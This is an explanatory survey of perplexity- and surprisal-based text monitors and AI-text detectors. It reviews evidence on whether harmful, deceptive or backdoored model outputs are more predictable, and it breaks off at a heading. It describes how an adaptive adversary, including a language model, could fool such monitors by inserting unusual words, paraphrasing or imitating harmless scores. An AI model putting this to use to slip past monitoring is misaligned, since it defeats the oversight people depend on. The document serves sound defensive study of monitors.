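# Whether monitors that flag predictable text can be evaded by surprising phrasing

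## Surprisal and the monitors that use it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every way it might continue. People mostly use these models to write, by drawing one word after another from those probabilities. The same probabilities can also be used to measure how predictable each word in an existing text is, given the words before it.

Some monitors, meaning programs that sort texts into suspect and harmless, use this measurement. A monitor may flag a text because its words are too easy to predict, on the theory that machine-written or harmful text is bland. A writer can try to evade such a monitor by writing less predictably. How well that works depends on what the monitor measures and how much the writer knows about it.

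### From probabilities to perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are drawn from a fixed list of whole words, word fragments and punctuation marks. GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", while the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated collection of English, splits it into "do" and "n't". Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) use this example in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* to show that measurements of surprisal depend on how the text is split.

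At each position the model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the tokens on its list. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the words "So long and thanks for" give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$s_i = -\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

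Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and surprisal is in nats because the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 0.44 has 0.82, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" has low surprisal and "Tokyo" high. Surprisal is a technical term and does not imply that the model has feelings.

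Entropy is the surprisal to expect at a position before the token appears. It averages the surprisals of all possible next tokens $v$, weighted by their probabilities:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \ln p(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Entropy is high where many continuations are open and close to zero where one of them is nearly certain.

Perplexity sums up a whole text of $n$ tokens. It is the exponential of the mean surprisal:

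$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Perplexity uses the mean surprisal per token because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks as the text gets longer. Without averaging, every long text would look surprising.

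In the example below, each word of the sentence "The dog barked loudly" is one token, "The" is given, and the probabilities are invented.

| Context | Possible next tokens | Token that appears | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog 0.25, cat 0.25, man 0.25, house 0.25 | dog | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| The dog | barked 0.5, ran 0.25, slept 0.25 | barked | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| The dog barked | loudly 0.8, twice 0.1, again 0.1 | loudly | 0.22 | 0.64 |

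The mean surprisal is 0.77 nats and the perplexity is 2.15. (The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, and the cube root of 1/0.1 is also 2.15.) The mean entropy is 1.02, so the sentence was more predictable than expected from the model's own probabilities.

Replacing "loudly" with "twice" raises the last surprisal to 2.30 and the mean to 1.46, and doubles the perplexity to 4.31. The entropies don't change, because each is fixed before its token appears. In a longer text, the odd word would also change later surprisals and entropies, because it would be part of their context.

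### Why a text has no perplexity of its own

Every number in that table depends on the invented model as well as the sentence. The model whose probabilities a monitor uses is called its scoring model, and it may be different from the model that wrote the text. In *When Less is More*, Han, Xu and Cai (2026) had five older models continue the openings of news articles, stories and forum answers, and compared the results with human writing. When each model scored its own output, a random machine-written text was more predictable than a random human one 87% of the time. When a different model, GPT-2-XL, scored the texts, the figure fell to 71%.

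Machine text can even be less predictable than human text when nobody is trying to evade detection. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one scoring model, Falcon-7B, on the output of eight generators. Texts from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were more predictable than human texts in 78% of comparisons. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the figure was 3%.

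Raw perplexities do not carry over between models either. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing them across models that split text into tokens differently. *Perplexed by Quality* (Jansen, Tong and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example, using simple models of adult web pages built from counts of short word sequences. The perplexity that best separated adult pages from others was 2,906 with 14 megabytes of training text and 13.51 with 140 megabytes. The pages used to choose the cut-off also changed, so the extra training text may not explain the whole drop, but neither number is meaningful apart from its own model.

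Surprisal also depends on how much of the preceding text the scoring model sees. A rare surname is surprising the first time it appears in a story and much less so the fifth time, unless the model can't see the earlier uses. Tang and colleagues build a detector on this effect. They score each token once with everything before it and once with only the token immediately before it, then measure how much the longer context helped predict it. Two tokens can have the same probability in full context but very different probabilities in short context. A monitor that reads only a chatbot's answer may therefore get different surprisal values from one that also reads the question.

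### Two opposite tests

Low-surprisal monitors use perplexity to flag text that is too predictable, while high-perplexity filters use it to flag text that is too surprising. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, is a low-surprisal monitor. It treats low average perplexity as a sign of machine authorship, according to *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025). Builders of training collections have used high-perplexity filters to clean web data, training a small model on Wikipedia and discarding pages to which the model assigns high perplexity.

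Jansen and colleagues reversed that Wikipedia method. They trained their scoring model on adult pages, so they flagged pages with low perplexity. The meaning of a low score therefore depends on the scoring model. With theirs, a low score meant that a page resembled adult web pages, but it was little indication of whether the page was bland in the everyday sense.

If both tests use the same scoring model, they flag opposite ends of the same scale. The thresholds of 2 and 5 nats are invented and correspond to perplexities of about 7 and 148.

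```
0         1         2         3         4         5         6   mean surprisal
|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|   (nats per token)
  low-surprisal     |                             |  high-perplexity
  monitor flags     |     neither flags           |  filter flags

            more unusual wording moves a text this way  --->
```

The low-surprisal monitor flags a text at 1.8 nats. Adding unusual words to raise it to 2.5 nats evades that monitor but brings the text closer to 5 nats, above which the filter flags it. Running both tests therefore limits how much surprise a writer can add without being caught, but texts between the two thresholds still pass. The defender could narrow this gap by moving the thresholds closer together, but that would also flag some ordinary writing, which falls in the same range.

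Some ordinary writing has low surprisal. In *Glitter*, Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2025) coloured the words of a sample administrative text by their surprisal under GPT-2, and stock phrases such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits" came out as highly predictable. A low-surprisal monitor would therefore tend to flag a harmless official letter. Harmful text may also have low surprisal, since *Training with Honeypots* (2026) reports that a range of models gave higher average log-probability to more harmful responses.

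### Thresholds and error rates

A monitor decides whether to flag a text by comparing its score to a threshold, and any threshold can lead it to miss target texts (the machine-written or harmful ones) or flag harmless ones. The true-positive rate is the share of target texts that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. If the monitor flags low-surprisal text, raising the threshold increases both rates.

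A monitor usually needs a low false-positive rate because harmless texts tend to far outnumber targets. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are targets, and a monitor has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 60 targets and 495 harmless texts, so about nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the monitor scores a random target text above a random harmless one. The 87% and 71% that Han and colleagues found are AUROCs. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. A value well below 50%, like the 3% for GPT-OSS-20B, means that the score separates the two groups but usually ranks harmless texts above target texts.

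A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still catch few machine-written texts. On the HART benchmark, Tang and colleagues found that average log-probability, which is mean surprisal with the sign changed, had an AUROC of 0.76 but caught only 15% of the machine-written texts at a 5% false positive rate. On two other benchmarks, its AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.43, and it caught about 9% on each. It therefore missed most of the texts before anyone edited them to evade it. Some detection scores perform much better, including the one Tang and colleagues propose, but they do more than average the surprisal.

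The same threshold can also produce different false positive rates on different collections. Tang and colleagues set their own detector to give 5% false positives on one collection, but the rate reached 6.95% on one of the others they tried.

### GLTR and the first warning about evasion

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is the best-known early attempt to detect machine-written text from its predictable words. This visual tool is based on the idea that text generators mostly pick from the top of the model's list of likely words, because fluent output seems to require it, while people choose words further down the list. For each word, it computes the probability, the rank among the candidates, and the entropy at that position. It then colours the ten most likely words green, the rest of the top hundred yellow, the rest of the top thousand red, and all others purple. Machine-written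 passages come out mostly green and yellow.

They tested the idea on 50 articles from each of six sources, three human-written and three machine-generated. Average word probability gave an AUROC of 0.71 ± 0.25 across held-out sources, so on some sources it was close to chance. The distribution over rank colours did better, at 0.87 ± 0.07. In a separate study, 35 students told real texts from generated ones with 54% accuracy unaided and 72% when they could see the colours.

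Gehrmann and colleagues noted that work from 2008 had found the opposite pattern in entropy, which they put down to the weaker generators of that time. They also expected problems if a generator started from a hidden opening text, which would change the probabilities, or if someone forced it to choose unlikely words. Forcing unlikely words would make the colours misleading, but it would also make the text less coherent, and so perhaps easier for a human reader to catch.

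### The adversary

An adversary of such a monitor is a person or language model that tries to get a target text past it. A person edits a finished text, such as a student's generated essay or a spammer's batch of reviews, and usually changes a few words or sentences at a time. A model produces the text itself, so it can adjust every word choice as it writes. It may do this because someone has set it up to avoid detection or because its training has rewarded output that monitors let through.

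The adversary's knowledge matters at least as much. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by how much the attacker knows, from black-box attacks (little or no knowledge of the system) to white-box attacks (full knowledge). For a surprisal monitor, three levels of knowledge are worth distinguishing.

- **Nothing.** The writer may not even know which way the monitor leans. Someone who expects a high-perplexity filter will make the text plainer, and against a low-surprisal monitor that is exactly the wrong move.
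- **The score.** The writer can submit texts and see what comes back, which NIST calls query access. A bare "flagged" or "passed" reveals little per attempt, while a numerical score shows whether each change helped.
- **The scoring model.** The writer can compute the surprisal of every token in private, before the monitor sees anything.

An adversary could plausibly know the scoring model. Černý and colleagues worked with open models because companies such as OpenAI and Google do not give outsiders the token probabilities of their commercial ones. Other outsiders who build monitors face the same restriction, and an adversary can download the same open models. The monitor's builder can then keep secret only which model it uses and where the threshold lies. A company that scores text with its own unreleased model is in a better position.

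An adaptive adversary is a writer who knows or can probe the monitor and changes the text in response. Testing against such a writer is harsher than testing against text written without the monitor in mind. NIST's reason for assuming so much knowledge is that it shows how a system holds up in the worst case.

Such a writer has three main ways to change the score. Insertion adds unusual words or characters to an otherwise unchanged text, which normally raises its average surprisal. Paraphrase rewords the text but keeps the meaning. Its effect on the score is harder to predict, since a rewrite can replace common words with rare ones or rare words with common ones. Imitation gives the text the same average surprisal as harmless writing, and perhaps the same variation from word to word. It is the hardest of the three, because the adversary has to know what harmless writing scores under the monitor's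 own model and still produce a text that serves its purpose.

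## Whether harmful text is more predictable than harmless text

A low-surprisal monitor can pick out harmful text only if that text is more predictable than the harmless text it is mixed with. This is plausible when the target is machine-written text, because text generators tend to choose likely words. It is less clear why a scam email would be easier to predict than a birthday message, or instructions for a crime easier to predict than a recipe. Studies differ on whether harmful text is more or less predictable, largely because they compare it with different things.

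### Support for the premise

The most direct support is in an appendix to *Training with Honeypots*, a paper mainly about training chatbots to give less useful answers when an attacker gets past their safety training. The appendix uses about 5,000 harmful requests, each with one response. An automated judge called StrongREJECT rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1. Nine open models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft then scored how predictable each response was, given the request.

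Mean surprisal fell as harmfulness rose under all nine models. The table gives the results in nats per token for four of them, including the models with the largest and smallest gaps.

| Scoring model | Harm score up to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.54 | 2.74 | 2.16 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 0.28 |
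| Phi-3-mini | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 0.19 |

For Gemma-3-4B, perplexity drops from about 34 for the least harmful responses to 9 for the most harmful, but for Phi-3-mini it drops only from 4.4 to 3.6.

The groups overlap a good deal. Under Llama-3.1-8B, the surprisals of the least harmful responses have a standard deviation of 0.64 nats, more than twice the gap. If the surprisals in each group follow a bell curve, the AUROC for telling the most harmful responses from the least harmful would be about 0.85 with Gemma-3-4B and between 0.62 and 0.69 with the other eight models. Leaving out the responses in the middle makes this task easier.

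Other results in the same study suggest that harm itself may not be the cause. The honeypots of the title are answers that sound harmful but are useless, such as malware instructions that tell the reader to tap the Ctrl key three times. StrongREJECT rated four sets of honeypots as fairly harmful, with average scores between 0.61 and 0.86. But an ordinary model typically gives honeypots a much lower probability than real harmful answers, which the researchers attribute to the honeypots' nonsensical sentences. When six safety researchers rated how much sense the texts made, on a scale from 0 to 4, honeypots averaged 1.48 and real harmful answers 3.65.

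A detailed answer to a harmful request may therefore score as both harmful and predictable because it is fluent and stays on the subject. A fluent answer to a harmless request could be just as predictable. Topic and length may also contribute to the gap, because the more harmful responses answer different requests from the less harmful ones.

Studies of misinformation offer less direct support. *The fingerprints of misinformation* (Carrasco-Farré, 2022) compared 92,112 news articles, of which 1,743 came from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian, and the rest from websites known for things like conspiracy theories, clickbait and junk science. On average, the misinformation was 3% easier to read and its vocabulary was 15% less diverse. For fake news and conspiracy theories alone, the differences were 8% and 18%. *Fake News are Easier, More Emotional and Less Complex*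 (Reali, 2025) found that fake news in Spanish also had simpler sentences and more familiar words than real news.

These findings fit the premise, since common words are usually easier to predict than rare ones. But familiar words can still form a sentence that is hard to predict, such as "The moon sells quiet soup." Reali used dictionaries that rate words for qualities such as familiarity, without considering the words around them. Carrasco-Farré calls the lexical measure "perplexity" but describes it as a measure of diversity, so the 15% can't be converted into a difference in nats.

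The choice of articles may also have exaggerated the contrast. Carrasco-Farré relied on volunteers' labels for whole websites, and the volunteers decided which sites counted as misinformation partly by checking the writing style for signs such as hyperbolic wording and frequent capitals. The reliable articles all came from three newspapers with professional editors, and a harmless local newsletter might also have a narrower vocabulary than the New York Times. In a later commentary for the London School of Economics, Carrasco-Farré warns that reputable outlets may adopt the simple, emotional style of misinformation to attract readers. If they do, plain language will become an even weaker sign of harm.

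### How the scoring model's training text sets the direction

A scoring model trained on adult pages, like that of Jansen and colleagues, makes such pages look predictable by design. Their larger model learned from 23,702 pages from OSCAR, a large collection of text from the web. On the test set, their best threshold reached an F1 score of 99%. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets that the monitor finds.)

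Jansen and colleagues then ran the model on two further parts of OSCAR, each with about 119,000 pages. Some of the training pages came from the first part, where the model flagged all 28 pages that already carried an adult-content label. In the second part, which was new to it, the model flagged only 4 of 31 such pages. The researchers suggest that the training pages, which came from the first 900 English files, did not represent the kinds of adult content in later files.

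The test set was also easier than the web at large. Its adult pages came from OSCAR, while its harmless texts came from other sources, including Wikipedia, company emails and YouTube subtitles. The model could have scored well partly by distinguishing web pages from other kinds of writing. Most of the adult test pages also had a perplexity below 5.31, which is very low for such a simple model. One likely explanation is that they repeated stock text from the training pages. Such a monitor would be good at finding near-copies of known pages but much worse at finding new ones.

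It is unclear how many of the model's flags were wrong. In the second part of OSCAR, it flagged 1,225 pages that had no adult label, along with the 4 that did. If the labels were complete, more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms. Jansen and colleagues count the extra pages as newly discovered harmful text, which may be right because the existing labels are sparse. The conventional classifiers they tried were clearly worse at avoiding false alarms. One trained on tweets flagged 78.7% of a gigabyte of web text in which only 23 pages had a harmful label.

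Training on truthful text has the opposite effect. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, wanted to identify false claims about COVID-19 without thousands of labelled examples. For each claim, they retrieved three relevant sentences from scientific papers or fact-checkers' sources. They then trained GPT-2 further on all the retrieved sentences and measured each claim's perplexity under the resulting model.

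They reasoned that a false claim combines words that rarely occur together in truthful text. In their example, after "5G communication transmits", the model gives "information" a probability of 0.7 (a surprisal of 0.36 nats) and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002 (8.5 nats). In a sample of eight claims, the four true ones had perplexities between 5.8 and 8.4, and the four false ones between 146 and 556.

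The results on the full test sets were much less striking. A perplexity threshold classified 75.4% of 142 scientific claims correctly. Since 101 of those claims were false, calling every claim false would have been right 71% of the time. On 340 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the method was right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than the 77% from calling every claim false.

Part of the problem is that the method favors claims that resemble the evidence, whether or not they are true. The true claim that COVID-19 spreads mainly through respiratory droplets scored 5.8, and one of the sentences retrieved for it is nearly identical. A false claim can also share most of its words with the evidence. Suppose 11 of a claim's 12 tokens each have a surprisal of 1.5 nats, and the other, a false word, has 8.5. The mean is 2.08 nats and the perplexity is 8, well below the thresholds of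 15 to 24 that Lee and colleagues used, so the claim would pass as true.

A low-surprisal monitor using Lee and colleagues' model would flag true claims before false ones. A general-purpose model has learned from both harmful and harmless text, so neither this result nor that of Jansen and colleagues shows which kind it would predict better.

### Comparisons with refusals and honest answers

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Instincts* that chatbots' harmful answers were less predictable than their safe ones, the reverse of what we would expect if harmful text were bland. They tested four chat models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They sorted the responses into safe refusals and harmful answers, and measured the mean entropy of each response under the model that wrote it.

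Harmful answers had higher entropy than refusals in all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers averaged 1.161 nats per token, compared with 0.477 for refusals. The gap was smallest in Qwen2.5-7B, at 1.016 compared with 0.651. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the typical spread) ranged from 0.58 to 1.02, so the differences were substantial but the groups overlapped. With the best threshold on entropy, a monitor's true-positive rate would exceed its false-positive rate by 57 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 30 for Llama-3.2-3B.

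Entropy is expected surprisal, so when a model samples tokens from its own unaltered probabilities, mean entropy and mean surprisal should be close over many responses. They can diverge if the sampling settings favour the most likely tokens, or if a different model scores the text.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how companies train chatbots. Chatbots get so much training in refusing that their refusals settle into a few familiar patterns, with little uncertainty about the next word. A jailbreak pushes a chatbot towards answers that it has been trained on less. Token entropies fit this explanation, as they were lowest for words that acknowledge a risk and highest for words that signal willingness to help.

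The researchers then trained the models to prefer their own low-entropy responses, without telling them which responses were safe. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99.1% of attacks, up from 84.3%. This is good evidence that the model's most predictable responses to harmful requests were mostly refusals. A monitor that flags predictable text would tend to flag those refusals and let the harmful answers through.

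However, refusals are an unusually formulaic kind of harmless text. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to what a monitor needs. They gave the same questions and scenarios to three open models, first with neutral instructions and then with instructions to answer incorrectly. Different versions of the instructions asked for false answers that sounded plain, honest or completely certain. For each response, they recorded the mean entropy and the mean probability of the tokens the model chose.

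The effect of instructions to answer falsely depended on the model. On 100 scenarios about ethically difficult choices, they raised mean entropy by 0.16 to 0.23 nats in GPT-OSS-20B and by 0.04 to 0.08 nats in GLM-4.7-Flash, but lowered it by 0.06 to 0.14 nats in Qwen3-32B. On two other collections of questions, entropy rose again for GPT-OSS-20B and mostly changed little for the other two models. A monitor tuned to catch false answers from GPT-OSS-20B on the ethical scenarios would therefore flag high entropy, which is the wrong direction for Qwen3-32B.

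An instruction to lie is part of the context and can change the token probabilities. Asad and colleagues also looked at responses that were deceptive without any such instruction, in scenarios with pressures or conflicting incentives. They used GPT-5-Nano to judge which responses were deceptive, then tested whether low token probability was a sign of deception. The AUROCs on two collections were 0.60 and 0.61 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.52 and 0.74 for GLM-4.7-Flash. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 0.75 on one of them, though with only 33 deceptive responses.

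All of these values are above 0.5, so the deceptive responses tended to be *less* predictable than the honest ones. A monitor that flagged high token probability instead would have had AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.48. (Mean probability is not quite the same as mean surprisal, because it averages the probabilities before taking any logarithm, but the two tracked each other closely across the experiments.)

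The same study tested models that other researchers had trained to give false answers to yes-or-no questions whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a morning timestamp. These models had no instruction to lie. In five of the six combinations of model and trigger that met the study's criteria, the false answers had lower token probabilities than correct answers to prompts without the trigger, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth, the AUROC was 0.45, close to chance.

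These results are stronger evidence against the premise than the comparison with refusals is, because the harmless text consists of real answers to ordinary questions. They do not settle whether the premise holds for harmful text in general, since a false answer to a yes-or-no question is very different from a threatening message or working malware. The models that wrote the answers also supplied the probabilities, with the full prompt in view, and in most of the tests these covered the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A monitor that uses another model to score only the final answer could get a different result.

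### The comparison a monitor needs

The findings are compatible because they don't all describe the same difference. Each depends on which texts represent harmless writing and where the probabilities come from.

| Study | Harmful text | Compared with | Scoring model | More predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training with Honeypots* | Very harmful answers | Less harmful answers | Nine open chat models | Very harmful answers |
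| Jansen and colleagues | Adult web pages | Texts from other sources | A model trained on adult pages | Adult pages |
| Lee and colleagues | False claims | True claims | GPT-2 trained further on evidence | True claims |
| Shen and colleagues | Harmful answers | Refusals | The model that wrote the text | Refusals |
| Asad and colleagues | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | The model that wrote the text | Varies, more often honest answers |

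Suppose a single scoring model gives refusals a mean surprisal of 0.5 nats, very harmful answers 1.6 and mildly harmful answers 1.9. These invented numbers are consistent with both *Training with Honeypots* and Shen and colleagues, because the most harmful answers are more predictable than the milder ones and less predictable than refusals. They don't show the surprisal of ordinary harmless answers, such as recipes, summaries and explanations of tax rules.

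If ordinary answers average 2.3 nats, the monitor has a useful signal. If they average 1.6, like the very harmful answers, it can do little better than chance. If they average 1.1, it will flag harmless answers such as recipes before dangerous ones. Ordinary answers make up most of what a chatbot writes, so their average affects the false-positive rate far more than the averages for refusals or mildly harmful answers do.

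The variety of harmful texts also doesn't show whether they are more predictable than harmless ones, because diversity measures how much texts differ from one another, while a monitor measures surprisal within a single text. A thousand phishing emails may each use a different pretext and still consist entirely of stock phrases. Conversely, if a spammer sends the same bizarre sentence a thousand times, the batch has no diversity, but each copy has high surprisal when the monitor scores it on its own.

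There is one case in which diversity and surprisal are directly linked. If a model answers the same prompt $q$ many times, drawing from its unaltered probabilities, the average total surprisal of its answers equals the entropy of the distribution over complete answers $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i s_i\right] = -\sum_y p(y \mid q) \ln p(y \mid q)$$

If a model nearly always gives the same refusal to a prompt, that refusal must be predictable to that model, at least on average. This link between repetition and predictability applies only to answers to a single prompt, scored by the model that wrote them. So even if harmful outputs turned out to be unusually similar to one another, or unusually varied, a monitor's builder would still have to measure their surprisal.

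A direct test would match harmful and harmless requests for format and length, so that it compares instructions with instructions and letters with letters. The same model would write both sets of answers, and the monitor's own scoring model would score them with the same context it has in deployment. Otherwise, a difference in surprisal might come from the type of document, or from comparing machine-written harmful text with human-written harmless text. The test would also need to measure how many harmful answers the monitor catches at a low false-positive rate, since a difference in means can be real but too small to be useful.

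None of the studies in the table does all of this. The study by Asad and colleagues comes closest, and its results mostly go against the premise. *Training with Honeypots* supports the premise consistently across nine models, but its results could come from fluency, which harmless answers share. The premise may hold for narrow targets, such as web pages that reuse the wording of known adult sites, but it has little support as a general claim about harmful text. A monitor that relied on it would probably miss much harmful text that nobody had altered to avoid detection.

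## How detectors score surprisal, and how unusual words move the score

There is better evidence that machine-written text is predictable than that harmful text is, and builders of AI-text detectors have developed most of the scores that use surprisal. The newer scores correct for factors that distort a simple average of surprisal, such as an unusual topic. Most of them still add up surprisals across the whole text, so a few very unlikely words can change the result.

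### Mean log-likelihood

The simplest score is mean log-likelihood, which is mean surprisal with the sign changed:

$$\text{LL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A higher score suggests that a machine wrote the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this score on news articles, stories and answers to biomedical questions, using the open model GPT-Neo as the scoring model. The average AUROC was 0.94 for text from ChatGPT and 0.82 for GPT-4.

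Mean log-likelihood can't distinguish an unusual choice of words from an unusual subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this "the capybara problem", after a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's answer is unsurprising to anyone who knows the request, but a detector usually receives only the answer. Without the request, the answer had a mean surprisal of 2.20 nats, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector using the mean alone would classify it as human. Conversely, a text that continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" has very low surprisal whoever wrote it.

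### Surprisal minus entropy

One remedy is to compare the surprisal of each token with the surprisal the model expected at that position, which is the entropy:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - H_i)$$

In the earlier example, "The dog barked loudly" had a mean surprisal of 0.77 nats and a mean entropy of 1.02, so its score is −0.25. Replacing "loudly" with "twice" raises the score to 0.44. A positive score means that the writer's tokens were, on average, less likely than tokens sampled from the model would be.

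Subtracting entropy also makes the measurement vary less from token to token, because some positions are harder to predict than others and the subtraction removes part of that variation. In ChatGPT's news articles, Bao and colleagues found that log-probability had a standard deviation of 2.19 across tokens, which fell to 1.63 when they subtracted entropy.

The new score no longer measures how bland the text is, because it averages zero for both dull and lively text when a model samples from the same unaltered probabilities that the monitor uses.

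*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to detect when a small reasoning model is going wrong. It notes that when such a model confidently repeats itself, surprisal and entropy are both close to zero, so their difference is too. On artificial token sequences, an alarm based on the running total of that difference caught 42% of confident loops and went off on 63% of healthy sequences. An official letter made of stock phrases could also score near zero, which is an advantage for a monitor meant to detect machine authorship but a drawback for one meant to detect predictable text.

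The score can still pick out chatbot text because chatbots' sampling settings often favour likely tokens. Bao and colleagues suggest that training on instructions and human feedback may strengthen this tendency. The text's surprisal then falls below the expected value under the scoring model, so the difference is negative.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Fast-DetectGPT is a faster successor to DetectGPT, which makes about a hundred lightly reworded versions of a text and computes the probability of each. DetectGPT relies on the assumption that rewording usually makes machine text less probable, while human text may become more or less so. Because each change alters the context of the words after it, the scoring model has to process every version separately. In one comparison by Bao and colleagues, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about 4 minutes.

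Fast-DetectGPT saves this time by leaving the original text in place and considering alternatives at one position at a time. A sampling model $q$ gives the probability of each alternative token $v$, and the scoring model $p$ gives its log-probability. Both use the actual preceding text as context, which the formulas below leave out for brevity:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i \ln p(x_i) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}, \qquad \tilde{\mu} = \sum_i \sum_v q(v)\ln p(v)$$

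$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 = \sum_i \left[\sum_v q(v)\ln^2 p(v) - \Big(\sum_v q(v)\ln p(v)\Big)^2\right]$$

The numerator of $D$ is the text's log-probability minus the average log-probability of the alternatives. The denominator is the expected standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities, so $D$ measures how many standard deviations the text's log-probability is above their average.

If the same model is used for both roles, $-\tilde{\mu}$ is the total entropy. The numerator is then total entropy minus total surprisal, which is the previous score with the sign reversed and without the division by $n$. Most of Fast-DetectGPT's advantage over DetectGPT comes from the numerator, and dividing by the standard deviation adds a little more.

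Bao and colleagues found that $D$ was typically around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text. Fast-DetectGPT reached AUROCs of 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with 0.94 and 0.82 for mean log-likelihood on the same collections. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues propose, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts:

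$$B = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_v q(v)\ln p(v)}$$

The numerator is the log-perplexity, another name for mean surprisal. The denominator, which Hans and colleagues call the cross-perplexity, is the mean surprisal that the scoring model would give to tokens drawn from a second, closely related model. They use the instruction-tuned version of the open model Falcon-7B as $p$ and the original version as $q$.

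Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901. The capybara passage had a surprisal of 2.20 and scored 0.73, so its cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0. Its surprisal was high for text in general but low for text on such a strange subject, and Binoculars correctly flagged it.

Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. When they asked Llama-2-13B to write in the style of a pirate, the miss rate rose by only one percentage point.

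They did not test deliberate attempts to evade detection, but they did score random sequences of tokens. These averaged about 1.35, which is further from the machine range than ordinary human writing. Very unlikely tokens therefore make a text less likely to be flagged, even when no person would have written them.

### DivEye

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that averages lose the rhythm of human writing, in which routine language alternates with bursts of surprise. Their detector, DivEye, computes nine features from the sequence of surprisals, including how surprisal changes from one token to the next:

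$$\Delta_i = s_i - s_{i-1}, \qquad \Delta^2_i = \Delta_i - \Delta_{i-1}$$

| Sequence | Features |
|---|---|
| Surprisal, $s_i$ | Mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis |
| First difference, $\Delta_i$ | Mean, variance |
| Second difference, $\Delta^2_i$ | Variance, entropy, autocorrelation |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

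Skewness and kurtosis use the third and fourth powers of that distance, measured in standard deviations:

$$\gamma_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \gamma_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

Skewness is positive when a few very surprising tokens stretch the distribution upwards, and kurtosis is high when extreme values are common. The "entropy" in the last row measures how irregular the second differences are, not how uncertain the model is about the next token. Autocorrelation measures whether each second difference tends to resemble the one before it.

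One of DivEye's nine features, the mean of the first differences in surprisal, carries almost no information. All surprisals except the first and last cancel, leaving $(s_n - s_1)/(n-1)$, which is close to zero for a long text.

A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from labelled examples how to combine the features. In the trained classifier, second differences accounted for 39% of the measured importance, the distribution of surprisal for 34% and first differences for 24%. Basani and Chen also used GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4-Turbo on similar topics. The human essays generally had higher mean surprisal and higher variance.

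DivEye generally outperformed Binoculars in the DivEye paper's tests. On texts from a generator missing from DivEye's training data, for example, DivEye had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for Binoculars.

### Eleven odd words

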